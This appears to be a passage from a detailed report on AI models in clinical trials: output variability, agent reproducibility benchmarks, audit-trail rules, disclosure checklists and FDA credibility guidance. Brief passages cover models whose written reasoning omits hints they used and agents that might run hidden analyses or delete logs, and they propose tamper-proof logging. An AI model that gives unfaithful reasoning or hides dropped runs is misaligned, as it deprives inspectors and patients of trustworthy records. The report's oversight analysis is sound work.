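The most detailed recent measurements are in Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026). Suzuki sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments, each a single model accessed through one service. Each request contained public FDA documents on a blood glucose meter and asked whether they met a requirement, such as testing at least two meters. The model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki repeated every request five times on each of two days.

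All 14 deployments varied their output on at least one request, and 12 changed at least one label. The table gives the number of requests, out of 70, on which the five runs of the first day differed in any way. The first row is an open model run on Suzuki's own server, with calculations that don't depend on batch size.

| Model and service | Label | Cited passages | Any part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
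| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

When Claude Opus 5.5 received the same request five times in one day, it chose "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. Setting the temperature to zero no longer helps much, because eight deployments rejected the setting and Google's four ignore it. Reducing the models' reasoning usually made their labels less consistent. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, the number of requests with a changed label rose from 14 to 42. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept the same labels all day, but one or two changed the next day under the same model name, so a one-day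 test would have missed the change.

The server caused much of the variation in the open model's output. When Suzuki switched off the batch-independent calculations and sent eight requests at a time, Gemma's output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and its label varied on five. Switching the calculations on made the run 18% slower. Even with them on, moving to another type of processor changed 30 of 650 labels on identical input.

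Averages hide most of this variation. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on clinical tasks had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points over five runs. But in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two identical GPT-5.4 runs sorted 1,131 records for a literature review and disagreed on 94, even though they kept similar numbers (493 and 509). In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra filled in 28,257 fields describing biomedical data. It gave the same answer in all three runs for 88.4% of them, or 93.5% when it worked as part of a specialised agent.

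A trial's result depends on the totals in each group, so changes that cancel out do little harm. Changes are most dangerous when the result is close to the threshold for success.

### Four patients out of 2,000

Frozen code avoids these problems because running a program doesn't involve the model that wrote it. The team has to keep the same software versions and fix the seed, the starting value for any random numbers the program uses, for example to fill in missing data. Rounding may still alter the last digits of a result, but it won't turn a p-value of 0.036 into 0.07. The model might well write a different program if someone asked it again, but that variation arises before the code is frozen, when the team can still compare the programs and settle the differences.

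Reproducibility also matters when the study itself uses an AI model. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and a model reads their records to decide who had a heart attack or stroke. It finds 100 events in the drug group and 130 in the control group, so a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.036, and the trial succeeds. In a rerun, the model gives the same answer for 99.8% of the patients, but it adds two events in the drug group and drops two in the control group. The count is now 102 against 128, the p-value is about 0.07, and the trial fails.

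The changes would go in both directions. Suppose the trial has 300 suspected events and a rerun changes the ruling on 12 of them, or 4%. That is towards the low end of the rates at which pairs of runs differed in Suzuki's less stable deployments, though reading device documents is a different task. If each change is equally likely to add or remove an event in either group, about one rerun in four would make the trial's result lose statistical significance. These errors don't systematically favour the drug, provided the model can't tell who received it, but they make the result of a close trial depend partly on chance.

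Differences between runs also give the sponsor a new way to break prespecification. A team that gets 102 against 128 could run the model again, hoping for a better result. The plan should therefore specify how many runs there will be and how to combine them, for instance by taking the majority ruling of five. The team should also save every ruling so that anyone can recompute the p-value. Even then, it may be impossible to get the same rulings again from the original records, especially after the provider retires the model.

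A fixed open model on fixed hardware would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make the rulings more accurate. Even if the model gives 102 against 128 every time, its rulings on the same four patients may be just as uncertain, and the identical results would hide this. It is probably better to run the model several times, treat the patients whose rulings change as doubtful, and refer their cases to the committee of physicians.

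Committees aren't fully reproducible either. In the telephone interview study, trained staff who listened to the same recordings disagreed on 8.1% of their judgements before they conferred. In the PLATO trial, which compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 18,624 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina, local doctors and a central committee disagreed on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main result. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, count 139 of these disagreements in ticagrelor's favour and 72 in clopidogrel's. They write that ticagrelor's benefit was not significant when calculated from the events the local doctors reported, whereas the official result was a hazard ratio of 0.84 (p < 0.001).

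Serebruany and colleagues are critics of the trial, and two of their confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so their hazard ratios deserve little weight. The counts are more useful, because a split of 139 to 72 is too uneven to be chance. The split could come from bias, as the critics argue, or from a committee that removed false events and so uncovered a real benefit. Either way, who classifies the events can matter as much as how the statisticians analyse them.

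Regulators don't generally require a model to give identical output every time. The one exception Suzuki found is a draft EU annex on AI in drug manufacturing, which covers only models with deterministic output and keeps language models out of critical uses. Its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models depending on the risk. Requiring identical output in trials would favour models that a sponsor runs itself over the strongest hosted ones. Nobody requires a committee to reach the same decision twice on the same data, so it seems more sensible to require sponsors to measure the variation and show that the result holds despite it.

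### Rebuilding 20 cancer studies

Agents can also check whether published results hold up. An early medical attempt, *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025), covered five studies of Alzheimer's disease, and the agents guessed which patients to include instead of following the papers' criteria. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*. Their benchmark, SEER-Repro, has 20 papers based on SEER, a programme of cancer registries that covers about 48% of the US population. Ten are the most cited papers that met the benchmark's criteria, and ten are more recent.

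They divided the papers' findings into 2,190 individual claims, such as a mean age at diagnosis of 63 for a rare breast cancer. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, received each paper, the registry data and the manuals, and wrote its own analysis. A numerical claim counted as reproduced if the agent's figure was within 5% of the published one, and as close if it was within 10%. A matching figure received no credit if the agent had used the wrong method or copied the answer.

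The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%), came close on 76 (3.5%) and failed on 420 (19.2%). The rate for individual papers ranged from 53.3%, for a study of cervical cancer, to 99.5%, for one of bone cancers, so the agent fully reproduced none of them. Full reproduction is rare elsewhere too. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set 93 tasks from 12 research areas, and the best agent earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. The success rate in SEER-Repro also depends on its 5% margin. For numerical claims, the rate was 76.6% with that margin and 57.6% with a 1% margin.

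Liu and colleagues sorted the 420 failures by cause, using a model and then reviewing its diagnoses against the saved evidence.

| Cause | Claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered data | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's own errors | 48 | 11.4% |
| Analysis too vaguely described | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause not found | 26 | 6.2% |
| Probable errors in the grading | 20 | 4.8% |

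The data problems come largely from changes to the registry. Its publishers removed Detroit from the main datasets in 2022, and an earlier revision dropped about 10,000 borderline tumours that the older papers had counted. The data the agent needed were unavailable for 212 claims, and its success rate would be about 86% without them. The agent's own errors account for only 2.2% of all claims, so it can already reproduce this kind of study well, and better models would not recover most of what it missed.

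We can learn less about the human papers from these results. None of the six causes is a mistake by the original authors, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the published numbers were wrong. A few mistakes may be among the 26 unexplained failures. The 47 vague descriptions are a clearer fault, which authors can easily avoid. The agent never had the original programs and had to rebuild each analysis from a written description. A published program would have shown what the authors did, though it wouldn't have supplied the missing data.

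### Which findings depend on a choice

Liu and colleagues then tested the robustness of the 579 findings that the agent had reproduced in full. Agents looked for analytic choices that might matter, such as which tumours to include. They replaced one choice at a time with a defensible alternative and reran the analysis. The researchers used four models in a structured procedure and two coding agents that worked more freely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the consequences from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a main conclusion needed serious qualification, lost its support or reversed.

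At least one of the six analysts raised such a flag on 55 findings (9.5%), and two or more did so on only 14. A coauthor with medical expertise closely examined ten flagged cases. Nine did not establish an important change under a defensible alternative, and one is unresolved.

One flagged case had the top score of 9. The original study of bone cancers found no significant improvement in survival after the 1990s, but the agent found one after defining the cancers by their location in the body. This definition added 3,974 records and changed which disease was being studied, so the reviewer judged it probably less defensible than the original choice. In seven of the other cases, the agent only qualified the paper's wording. In one of these, it correctly objected that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no risk, but the paper had already included caveats.

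The unresolved case concerns melanomas of the head and neck. The paper attributed their rising incidence mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, after testing the trends there and elsewhere separately. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.46). Researchers often overlook that two trends may be the same even when only one is statistically significant. The finding reproduces, but its robustness is in doubt. The data are noisy, however, and the reviewer wanted a statistician's opinion.

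The agents are much better at rebuilding an analysis than at judging whether an alternative is reasonable. A journal could still use them, because reading 55 flagged findings takes far less time than reanalysing 579, but it should expect most flags to be false alarms. Ten cases are too few to say what share, since one real problem in ten is compatible with a true rate of over 40%. Nobody reviewed the 524 unflagged findings, and because different analysts mostly flagged different findings, a seventh analyst would probably have flagged others.

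Liu and colleagues take the results as an encouraging sign that these medical papers are robust, in contrast to the social science datasets in the many-analyst experiments. That is plausible, but most of the papers count cancers and follow trends, which leaves less room for choice than estimating a treatment's effect. The test also left out 322 findings that the agent could not fully reproduce, which may well include those that depend most on an unstated decision.

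### 180 studies in the social sciences

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) covered more studies and checked one main claim in each. Claude Opus 4.7 analysed 180 studies five times each and produced a usable estimate for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. In the 82 studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, the model matched the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. The humans could choose their own methods, so the model's higher match rate doesn't show that it is the better analyst.

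The 24% and SEER-Repro's 77.4% measure different things. Liu and colleagues asked the agent to follow the paper's method, and most of the claims they tested are simple counts, rates and averages. Holtdirk and colleagues asked for one reasonable test of a claim. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so they used data from later replication attempts, and the match was worse there.

With the methods section removed from the papers, the share of matching effect sizes stayed at 24%, and with only the abstract it was 22%. The model apparently chose its analysis from the claim and the dataset, regardless of what the authors had done. Its 80% is therefore closer to a measure of robustness than of computational reproducibility. A journal that wants to know whether the authors' analysis gives the published number should ask for their program and run it, which requires no judgement from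 a model.

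## Records, disclosure and human responsibility

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who did what to the data, when and why. Rerunning a program can confirm a number, but it can't show how the program was chosen. In the heart failure trial with 291 patients per group, success could depend on how the analysis treated the ten patients who left early. Suppose an agent's final program counts them as having no event. The result is computationally reproducible because the program gives the same p-value every time. An inspector would still want to know whether the agent chose that rule before or after unblinding, which the program alone can't show.

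A result can also be traceable without being reproducible. If a sponsor uses a hosted model to identify which patients had heart attacks, and saves every record the model processed and every output, an inspector can follow each event from the hospital chart to the p-value. However, running the model again on the same records might produce different outputs.

### What the rules require

The main international text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), whose core took effect in the EU in July 2025. British law counts E6 as part of good clinical practice and, according to the government guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, makes sponsors responsible for developing and maintaining trial-specific computer systems.

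Under E6, a sponsor can transfer work to a service provider but keeps "the ultimate responsibility for the sponsor's trial-related activities". E6 defines a service provider as a person or organisation whose service the sponsor uses to carry out trial activities, which seems to include a company that hosts an AI model. If so, the sponsor should have an agreement that requires the company to keep essential records and let inspectors see them. An AI company's standard terms are unlikely to include this. E6 does allow a provider to rely on its existing quality processes if they suit the trial. A sponsor also has a good argument for lighter requirements if it uses a model only to draft code, which its own staff then check and freeze.

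For statistics, the sponsor should ensure that data transformations and derivations can be traced, and should keep the programming records behind every reported result, including the quality checks. Outputs should be dated, time stamped and traceable to the statistical programs that produced them. Once a trial is unblinded, the data and the planned analysis should be changed only in "exceptional circumstances", and the trial report should list any changes.

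An audit trail is the automatic record of these events, and should show "by whom, when and, where applicable, why" entries and changes were made. E6 applies the term to actions "manual or automated" and lets a sponsor attribute a correction to a computer system, so an agent can appear in the trail under its own name. But access controls also have to make actions attributable to an individual. The simplest way to meet both the audit trail and access control requirements is to give each agent its own account and make a named person answerable for it.

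The older American rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that record when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information." Companies must validate their systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance", which is difficult with a model that can give different answers to the same question. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and written policies must hold that person accountable for what they sign, so an AI agent can't sign records.

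Part 11 does not define an operator, and its drafters presumably had a person at a keyboard in mind. If an agent deletes 40 duplicate rows, the operator could be the agent or the statistician who started it. A cautious sponsor would record both. In its 2003 guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA acknowledged complaints that some readings of the rule raise costs and discourage new technology. The agency said it would generally not enforce several provisions, including those on validation and audit trails, but that other record-keeping rules still applied. The audit trail clause is therefore less strict in practice than it looks, but a sponsor still has to be able to show where its results came from.

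### What an inspector would ask of an agent

E6 gives criteria for deciding which records are essential and a list that it calls incomplete, which includes analysis programs, quality control records and outputs. The list doesn't include prompts, but a record is also essential if an inspector would need it to evaluate how the sponsor ran the trial. By that test, the prompts behind the primary analysis are probably essential, but a request to reformat a table isn't. Citeline, a trade publisher, expects this flexible approach to cause some disputes during inspections.

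| Inspector's question | What the sponsor can keep | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | Its dated name, its settings and the time of every request | Changes the provider made under the same name |
| What instructions did it receive? | Every prompt, including standing instructions in the agent software | Instructions the provider added |
| What did it do? | Every command, program version, output and error | Little, if the agent cannot edit the log |
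| What had it seen? | A list of every file it opened | What it learned in training about similar trials |
| What did it try and drop? | Every analysis it ran, with the results | Runs on another account or another copy of the data |
| Why did it choose this analysis? | The reasons it wrote down | Whether those reasons drove the choice |
| Who approved the result? | A named person's signature and the date | How carefully that person looked |

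Most of these records take little storage, since a million tokens of text take up only about four megabytes. But software that the agent cannot alter has to write the log, because an agent with permission to delete files may also be able to delete the log.

Analyses that were run and then dropped are the hardest to account for. A complete log of one session does not rule out an earlier session in which somebody ran the agent on a private copy of the data and learned which analysis worked. The sponsor can make such hidden runs difficult by controlling the data instead of the agent, keeping the unblinded data in only one place, on a system that logs every access.

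An agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence than its commands. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer showed that it had used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may report their reasoning more faithfully, but an inspector should still give more weight to the order of events than to the explanation. If the agent first opened the treatment codes at 14:05 and changed its rule for missing patients at 14:20, its justification for the change doesn't matter much.

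The logs also create a privacy problem. An agent that reads hospital notes will copy pieces of them into its log, and the sponsor then has to protect that log like any other patient data. E6 allows a sponsor to change an audit trail when personal information gets into it by mistake, as long as the sponsor documents the change and the reason for it.

### Records that outlast the model

OpenAI released o1-mini, the model behind the AI rulings in PARADISE-MI, in September 2024 and removed it from its service for developers about 13 months later, in October 2025. E6 leaves the retention period for trial records to national rules. US sponsors must keep theirs for two years after FDA approves the drug, so if a trial takes three years and the review takes one, the records must last about six years. EU law requires records to be kept for at least 25 years after the trial ends, which for a trial ending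 this month means until at least December 2051. No commercial model available today is likely to still be on sale then.

Retiring a model does little harm if it only wrote the trial's method, because the frozen program still runs and the sponsor loses only the chance to question the model. The loss is greater when the model's rulings are the trial's data. If an inspector doubts 12 rulings in 2031, nobody can test the retired model on similar charts to see whether it tends to make that mistake. Physicians can still judge the 12 cases afresh using the saved charts and rulings, and that may be enough. Under E6, archives should allow "retrieval and readability", which is less than being able to run the system again.

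A sponsor that wants to be able to rerun a model later can use an open one and archive it. The Gemma model that Suzuki tested has 31 billion parameters and takes up 62 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The sponsor would also need to preserve the software and record the hardware, since changing the processor altered some of Gemma's labels. Among companies that host their models, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps a later rerun possible in principle, but it gives customers and inspectors no right to one.

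### What authors have to disclose

Most readers of a medical paper will never see an audit trail, so they depend on what the authors report. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (Luo, Tham and colleagues, 2025, *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*) presents a checklist called GAMER. It has nine items, chosen after 44 experts rated possible items over two rounds.

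| Item | What authors report |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether they used generative AI at any step of the study or manuscript |
| 2 | The tool, its version or release date, and when they used it |
| 3 | Any specific prompting technique, with the unedited responses |
| 4 | The original model, if they built or fine-tuned their own tool |
| 5 | The tool's role in each phase of the study |
| 6 | Which sections or paragraphs it contributed to |
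| 7 | How they verified and modified what it produced |
| 8 | How they protected private data |
| 9 | Whether it may have influenced the interpretation, accuracy or conclusions |

The explanation of item 9 cites software code as a case where the results may not match what the authors intended. Luo and colleagues also advise authors to keep their dialogue records and, if possible, submit them with the manuscript. This works well for a chatbot that answered six questions, but for an agent that made thousands of requests, "unedited responses" could mean a file that nobody reads. No item specifically covers how many analyses the agent ran before the reported one. A tenth item for that number would be short and probably more useful than the full transcript.

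The panel considered an item naming the person responsible for the AI's use but dropped it because all authors are already responsible for everything in a paper. That is the normal rule in publishing, but without the item, readers cannot tell whether a statistician or a medical student supervised the agent.

Disclosures that follow the guidelines can also be hard to interpret. *Vitamin D and calcium status in pre-eclampsia and pregnancy-induced hypertension*, which follows GAMER, names ChatGPT with GPT-5 and an August 2025 update of Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to the paper, the tools helped structure statistical queries and check numbers but took no part in the primary analysis, and the authors verified all calculations in standard software. The line between structuring a query and doing the analysis is not obvious. Google released the last stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024,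 so the August 2025 update was probably to the app, and readers can't be sure which model was used.

In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations. Under that section, authors should disclose which AI tool they used and why. They should not list AI as an author, because a model cannot answer for the work if someone challenges it. Editors and reviewers should not upload manuscripts to AI systems that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors agree. A journal that wants an agent to check the statistics of submitted papers will therefore need a system that guarantees confidentiality or the authors' permission.

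The JAMA Network tightened its rules on AI use in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that the rules ban AI-generated references, opinion pieces and letters, and require authors to disclose AI use in the acknowledgments. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) adds that authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit.

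Two other checklists cover the analysis itself. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) updated the checklist for reports of finished trials, whose older version the three models disagreed about. Authors should now state where readers can find the statistical analysis plan (item 3) and the statistical code (item 4), and report important changes to the trial, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason" (item 10). *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) updated the checklist for trial protocols. Investigators should state in advance how others will get the plan and code, whether the data analysts will be blinded, and how missing data will be handled.

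No SPIRIT item mentions AI, but the checklist applies to AI-written methods as it stands, because readers can inspect a published program whoever wrote it. Item 10 of CONSORT may matter most for agents. Authors usually take it to cover the unplanned analyses they report, but read literally, it also covers any that an agent ran and dropped, even if there were 99 of them. The authors could list these from a log.

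Checklists seem to be associated with more complete reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 trials in which journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items, though they caution that this can't prove the endorsement caused the improvement.

### How often authors disclose AI use

The GAMER checklist depends on an honest answer to item 1, but few authors report using AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found disclosures in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 journals. Earlier studies had suggested that 28% to 76% of researchers use AI. If those figures apply here, between one in 13 and one in five of those who used AI disclosed it.

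JAMA Network journals have required authors and reviewers to answer questions about AI since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI in Medical Journals* by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. Only 3.3% of submissions declared any AI use, according to a summary on the blog Awesome Capital, *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). Of the declared uses, 68% were for correcting or refining language.

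Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, tried to measure AI use directly by running a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. The share it flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 0% in January 2022 to about 11% in March 2025. Six of the 195 flagged articles (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing.

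Detectors make mistakes, and this one flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a single month before chatbots were popular. If it wrongly flags 1% of articles, about 73 of the 195 flags are false. Authors would still have disclosed AI use in only 6 of the remaining 122 articles, or 5%. The detector also missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use, although those authors may have used it only lightly.

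These figures have a larger gap for clinical methods, because Wolfrath and colleagues deliberately excluded disclosures about analysis code and most of the JAMA disclosures were about language. An undisclosed AI agent in the analysis could change a trial's result, which polishing the English rarely does. Published code would help, because readers could check the analysis even if its authors never mentioned AI.

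### Whether human review is enough

All these rules hold a person responsible. ICMJE states that "humans are ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of AI-assisted content. One could naturally argue from this that a method's origin doesn't matter if a competent human reviews and signs it. That requires a reviewer who can see what matters, has the skill and time to judge it, and isn't swayed by the draft.

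Reviewers often don't see enough of an analysis to judge it. The experts who passed analyses with opposite conclusions had only a summary of each. Defenders of supervised use can fairly reply that the fault lies in what the reviewers received. With a complete log, a simple program could check whether the agent accessed the treatment codes before the analysis plan was locked, and no one would have to read the whole log.

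Time is a harder constraint. One agent in that experiment fitted 100 models, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than eight hours. Statistical skill is also scarce, especially in university teams without a statistician. Even the biostatisticians who checked invented trial tables missed more than half of the planted errors.

The usual reply is that review should be proportionate to risk, as E6 recommends. A statistician can concentrate on the primary endpoint, test the program on simulated patients and have someone else write a second version. This is a good answer, but it replaces reading the program with testing it, and a signature on 300 tables is then weak evidence that any but the most closely reviewed are accurate.

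People also defer to a draft. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Programmers may have a similar problem. In an experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. That assistant dates from 2022 and was far weaker than current ones, but reviewers have more reason to stop looking for mistakes as assistants make fewer of them.

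The best evidence for supervised use of AI also comes from mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, without a significant rise in false alarms. So people who tend to defer to AI can still do better with it than without it if the workflow is well designed.

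In breast screening, a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether the radiologist was right, so a hospital can measure how well its system works and correct it. Statistical analysis has no comparable way to confirm that a p-value was valid. A sponsor can create some of that feedback by planting known errors in AI-written programs and counting how many its reviewers catch. It can also ask the statistician to write down the expected method and likely pitfalls before opening the draft, so that the first judgement is independent.

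Signatures could also be more informative. Part 11 already requires a signed record to state what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A statistician who signs an AI-written program as its author is claiming to understand every line. A reviewer could add to the signature which parts they read, which they tested and which they accepted without checking.

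## Credibility for a stated use: what regulators ask of AI models

When a model's outputs become trial data, inspecting the model can't show whether to trust those outputs. Regulators therefore ask the sponsor for evidence that the model is credible in its context of use, meaning that trust in how well it does one specific job is justified. FDA's 2025 draft guidance describes how to collect that evidence.

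### Why no model is approved in general

A model can be useful in one context of use and much less useful in another, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a language model recognises 95% of strokes in medical notes and correctly rules out a stroke in 95% of patients who didn't have one. If hospital staff have already picked out the suspected strokes, and half of these are real, then 95% of the patients whom the model labels as having had a stroke actually had one. If the sponsor runs the model on every patient in the trial, and 2% had a stroke, only 28% of the labelled patients actually had one.

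In practice the error rates would change too, because notes differ between hospitals, countries and diseases. A good score on a medical exam or in one trial is therefore weak evidence about the next use, and the FDA has no approval for a general-purpose model as such. Medical devices have their own rules, and the agency may be considering a broader approach for them. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach". Going by the name, this would test a set of skills instead of each use separately, somewhat as medical boards license doctors.

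How much evidence the FDA wants depends on model risk, which combines model influence (how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be). In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model is used to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The model's output is the only evidence used and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks photographs of vials to see whether they contain the right volume of a drug. The wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, but the factory also measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium. A sponsor can therefore lower the risk without improving the model, by adding evidence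 that doesn't depend on it.

### What the draft covers, and its status

The draft applies to animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring after approval. It leaves out drug discovery and uses for internal efficiency. The FDA doesn't explain why it excludes drug discovery, but the choice makes sense. If a model proposes a useless molecule, later tests should reject it, and the company bears most of the cost.

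The draft applies less clearly to an AI-written analysis program. Once frozen, the program is ordinary software, and no AI model produces the p-value. But an error in the program would make the trial's results unreliable, so using AI to write it doesn't count as mere internal efficiency. The FDA's two factors still give a sensible answer, because the consequence of an error in the main analysis is high, while the model's influence is low if a statistician independently writes a second version. A careful definition of "model" would settle the matter, and according to RAPS, the drug industry's lobby group PhRMA asked the agency for a definition in a comment on the draft.

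The guidance was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* called it a draft in mid-2026, as did a page that the software vendor IntuitionLabs updated on 15 October, and the FDA doesn't seem to have announced a final version since. Even a final version would not be binding. The agency already has plenty of experience to draw on, with over 800 submissions containing AI components since 2016, a figure RAPS attributes to former official Tala Fakhouri.

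The FDA's drug centre is also planning narrower guidance on AI. Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) lists guidance on the quality of AI used in manufacturing. In July the centre added guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

Several people behind the agency's AI plans have left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, names the commissioner, Marty Makary, the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. Makary had promoted Elsa, a language model that helps FDA staff summarise and draft documents, and a single agency-wide AI strategy. The departures mostly put that internal programme in doubt. Fakhouri, who now works for the research company Parexel, told PharmaVoice that policy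 on how drug companies use AI had not changed and probably would not. He also estimated that even the fastest new guidance would take about a year, which is long compared with the life of a commercial model. Readers looking for newer US documents may need to search for "Super Intelligence", since a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

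### A stroke model in seven steps

Suppose a company is testing whether a drug prevents a second stroke in 10,000 people who have had one. Half take the drug and half take a placebo. Hospital staff report every suspected stroke, and the company wants to use a language model, instead of the usual committee of physicians, to classify each report as a stroke or not.

Step 1 is to define the question of interest, here whether the patient had a new stroke after joining the trial. The company has to say what counts as a new stroke, for example symptoms that last at least 24 hours or fresh damage on a brain scan. The word "new" matters because every patient has had a stroke before, so nearly all the notes mention one.

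In step 2, the company defines the context of use. The model will read the notes, scan reports and discharge letters of each reported patient and label the event as a stroke or not. No physician will check the labels. The FDA wants a detailed description of the model's role and scope, so the company should also list the languages and types of record and explain what happens when a record is missing.

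Step 3 assesses risk. The model's influence is high because it alone decides the trial's endpoint. The consequence of an error is also high because wrong labels could lead to an ineffective drug being approved or an effective one being rejected.

Step 4 is a plan for establishing credibility, and it takes the most work. The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the plan and the risk rating with the agency beforehand. For a high-risk model, it may ask for the architecture, the parameters, the training method and the data the developer first trained it on. A company that rents a hosted model usually can't supply these details, because AI developers publish little about them. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) notes that drug companies often use models from third parties, so the problem will be common. Developers of open models release the parameters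 but often not the training data. The FDA asks for these details only "as applicable", and companies will need to find out early what it accepts instead.

The plan also covers the test, which must use data independent of anything used to develop the model. The company has notes on 600 suspected strokes from an earlier trial, of which a committee confirmed 300, and the notes were never public. If the team uses some of these cases to improve its prompt, those cases become development data and no longer count as test data. The plan should set in advance how well the model must perform, and the FDA wants a confidence interval around every performance measure. If the model finds 285 of the 300 confirmed strokes, its sensitivity is 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 97%.

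But that figure can hide an error that favours the drug. Suppose the new drug has no effect on strokes, and each group has 200. The drug often causes dizziness, so doctors sometimes record the early signs of a stroke as a side effect, and the model repeats the mistake from their notes. It finds 95% of the strokes in the placebo group (190) and 80% in the drug group (160), an apparent reduction of 16%. About 37% of such trials would show a significant benefit, compared with 2.5% if the labels were right. The 600 cases can't reveal this error because the older trial tested a different drug. To detect it, the company could have physicians judge a random sample of events in the new trial without knowing which group each patient was in, then compare the model's miss rate in the two groups after unblinding. A committee reading the same notes might also be misled, though it could ask to see the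 scans.

In step 5, the company runs the frozen model and prompt on the 600 cases. It should run them several times, because the FDA suggests repeatability studies as one way to measure uncertainty and hosted models can change their answers between runs. In step 6, it writes a report, which must include the results and any departures from the plan, such as leaving out 11 patients whose records were too long for the model. The FDA and the company agree on whether the report goes into the application or stays on file for inspectors.

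Step 7 is to judge whether the model is adequate for its context of use. Suppose 40 of the 300 patients with strokes had no brain scan. If the model found 28 of those 40 strokes and 257 of the other 260, its sensitivity would be 70% without a scan and 99% with one. FDA lists five possible responses to an inadequate result. The sponsor can add other evidence to rely less on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use.

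The obvious choice is to have physicians judge every event without a scan and every event whose label changes between runs. That lowers the model's influence but creates a new context of use, so the company has to go back to step 2 and test the physicians and the model working together. The FDA warns against evaluating the model in isolation when people are involved. That warning makes sense because physicians who see the model's label first may simply agree with it.

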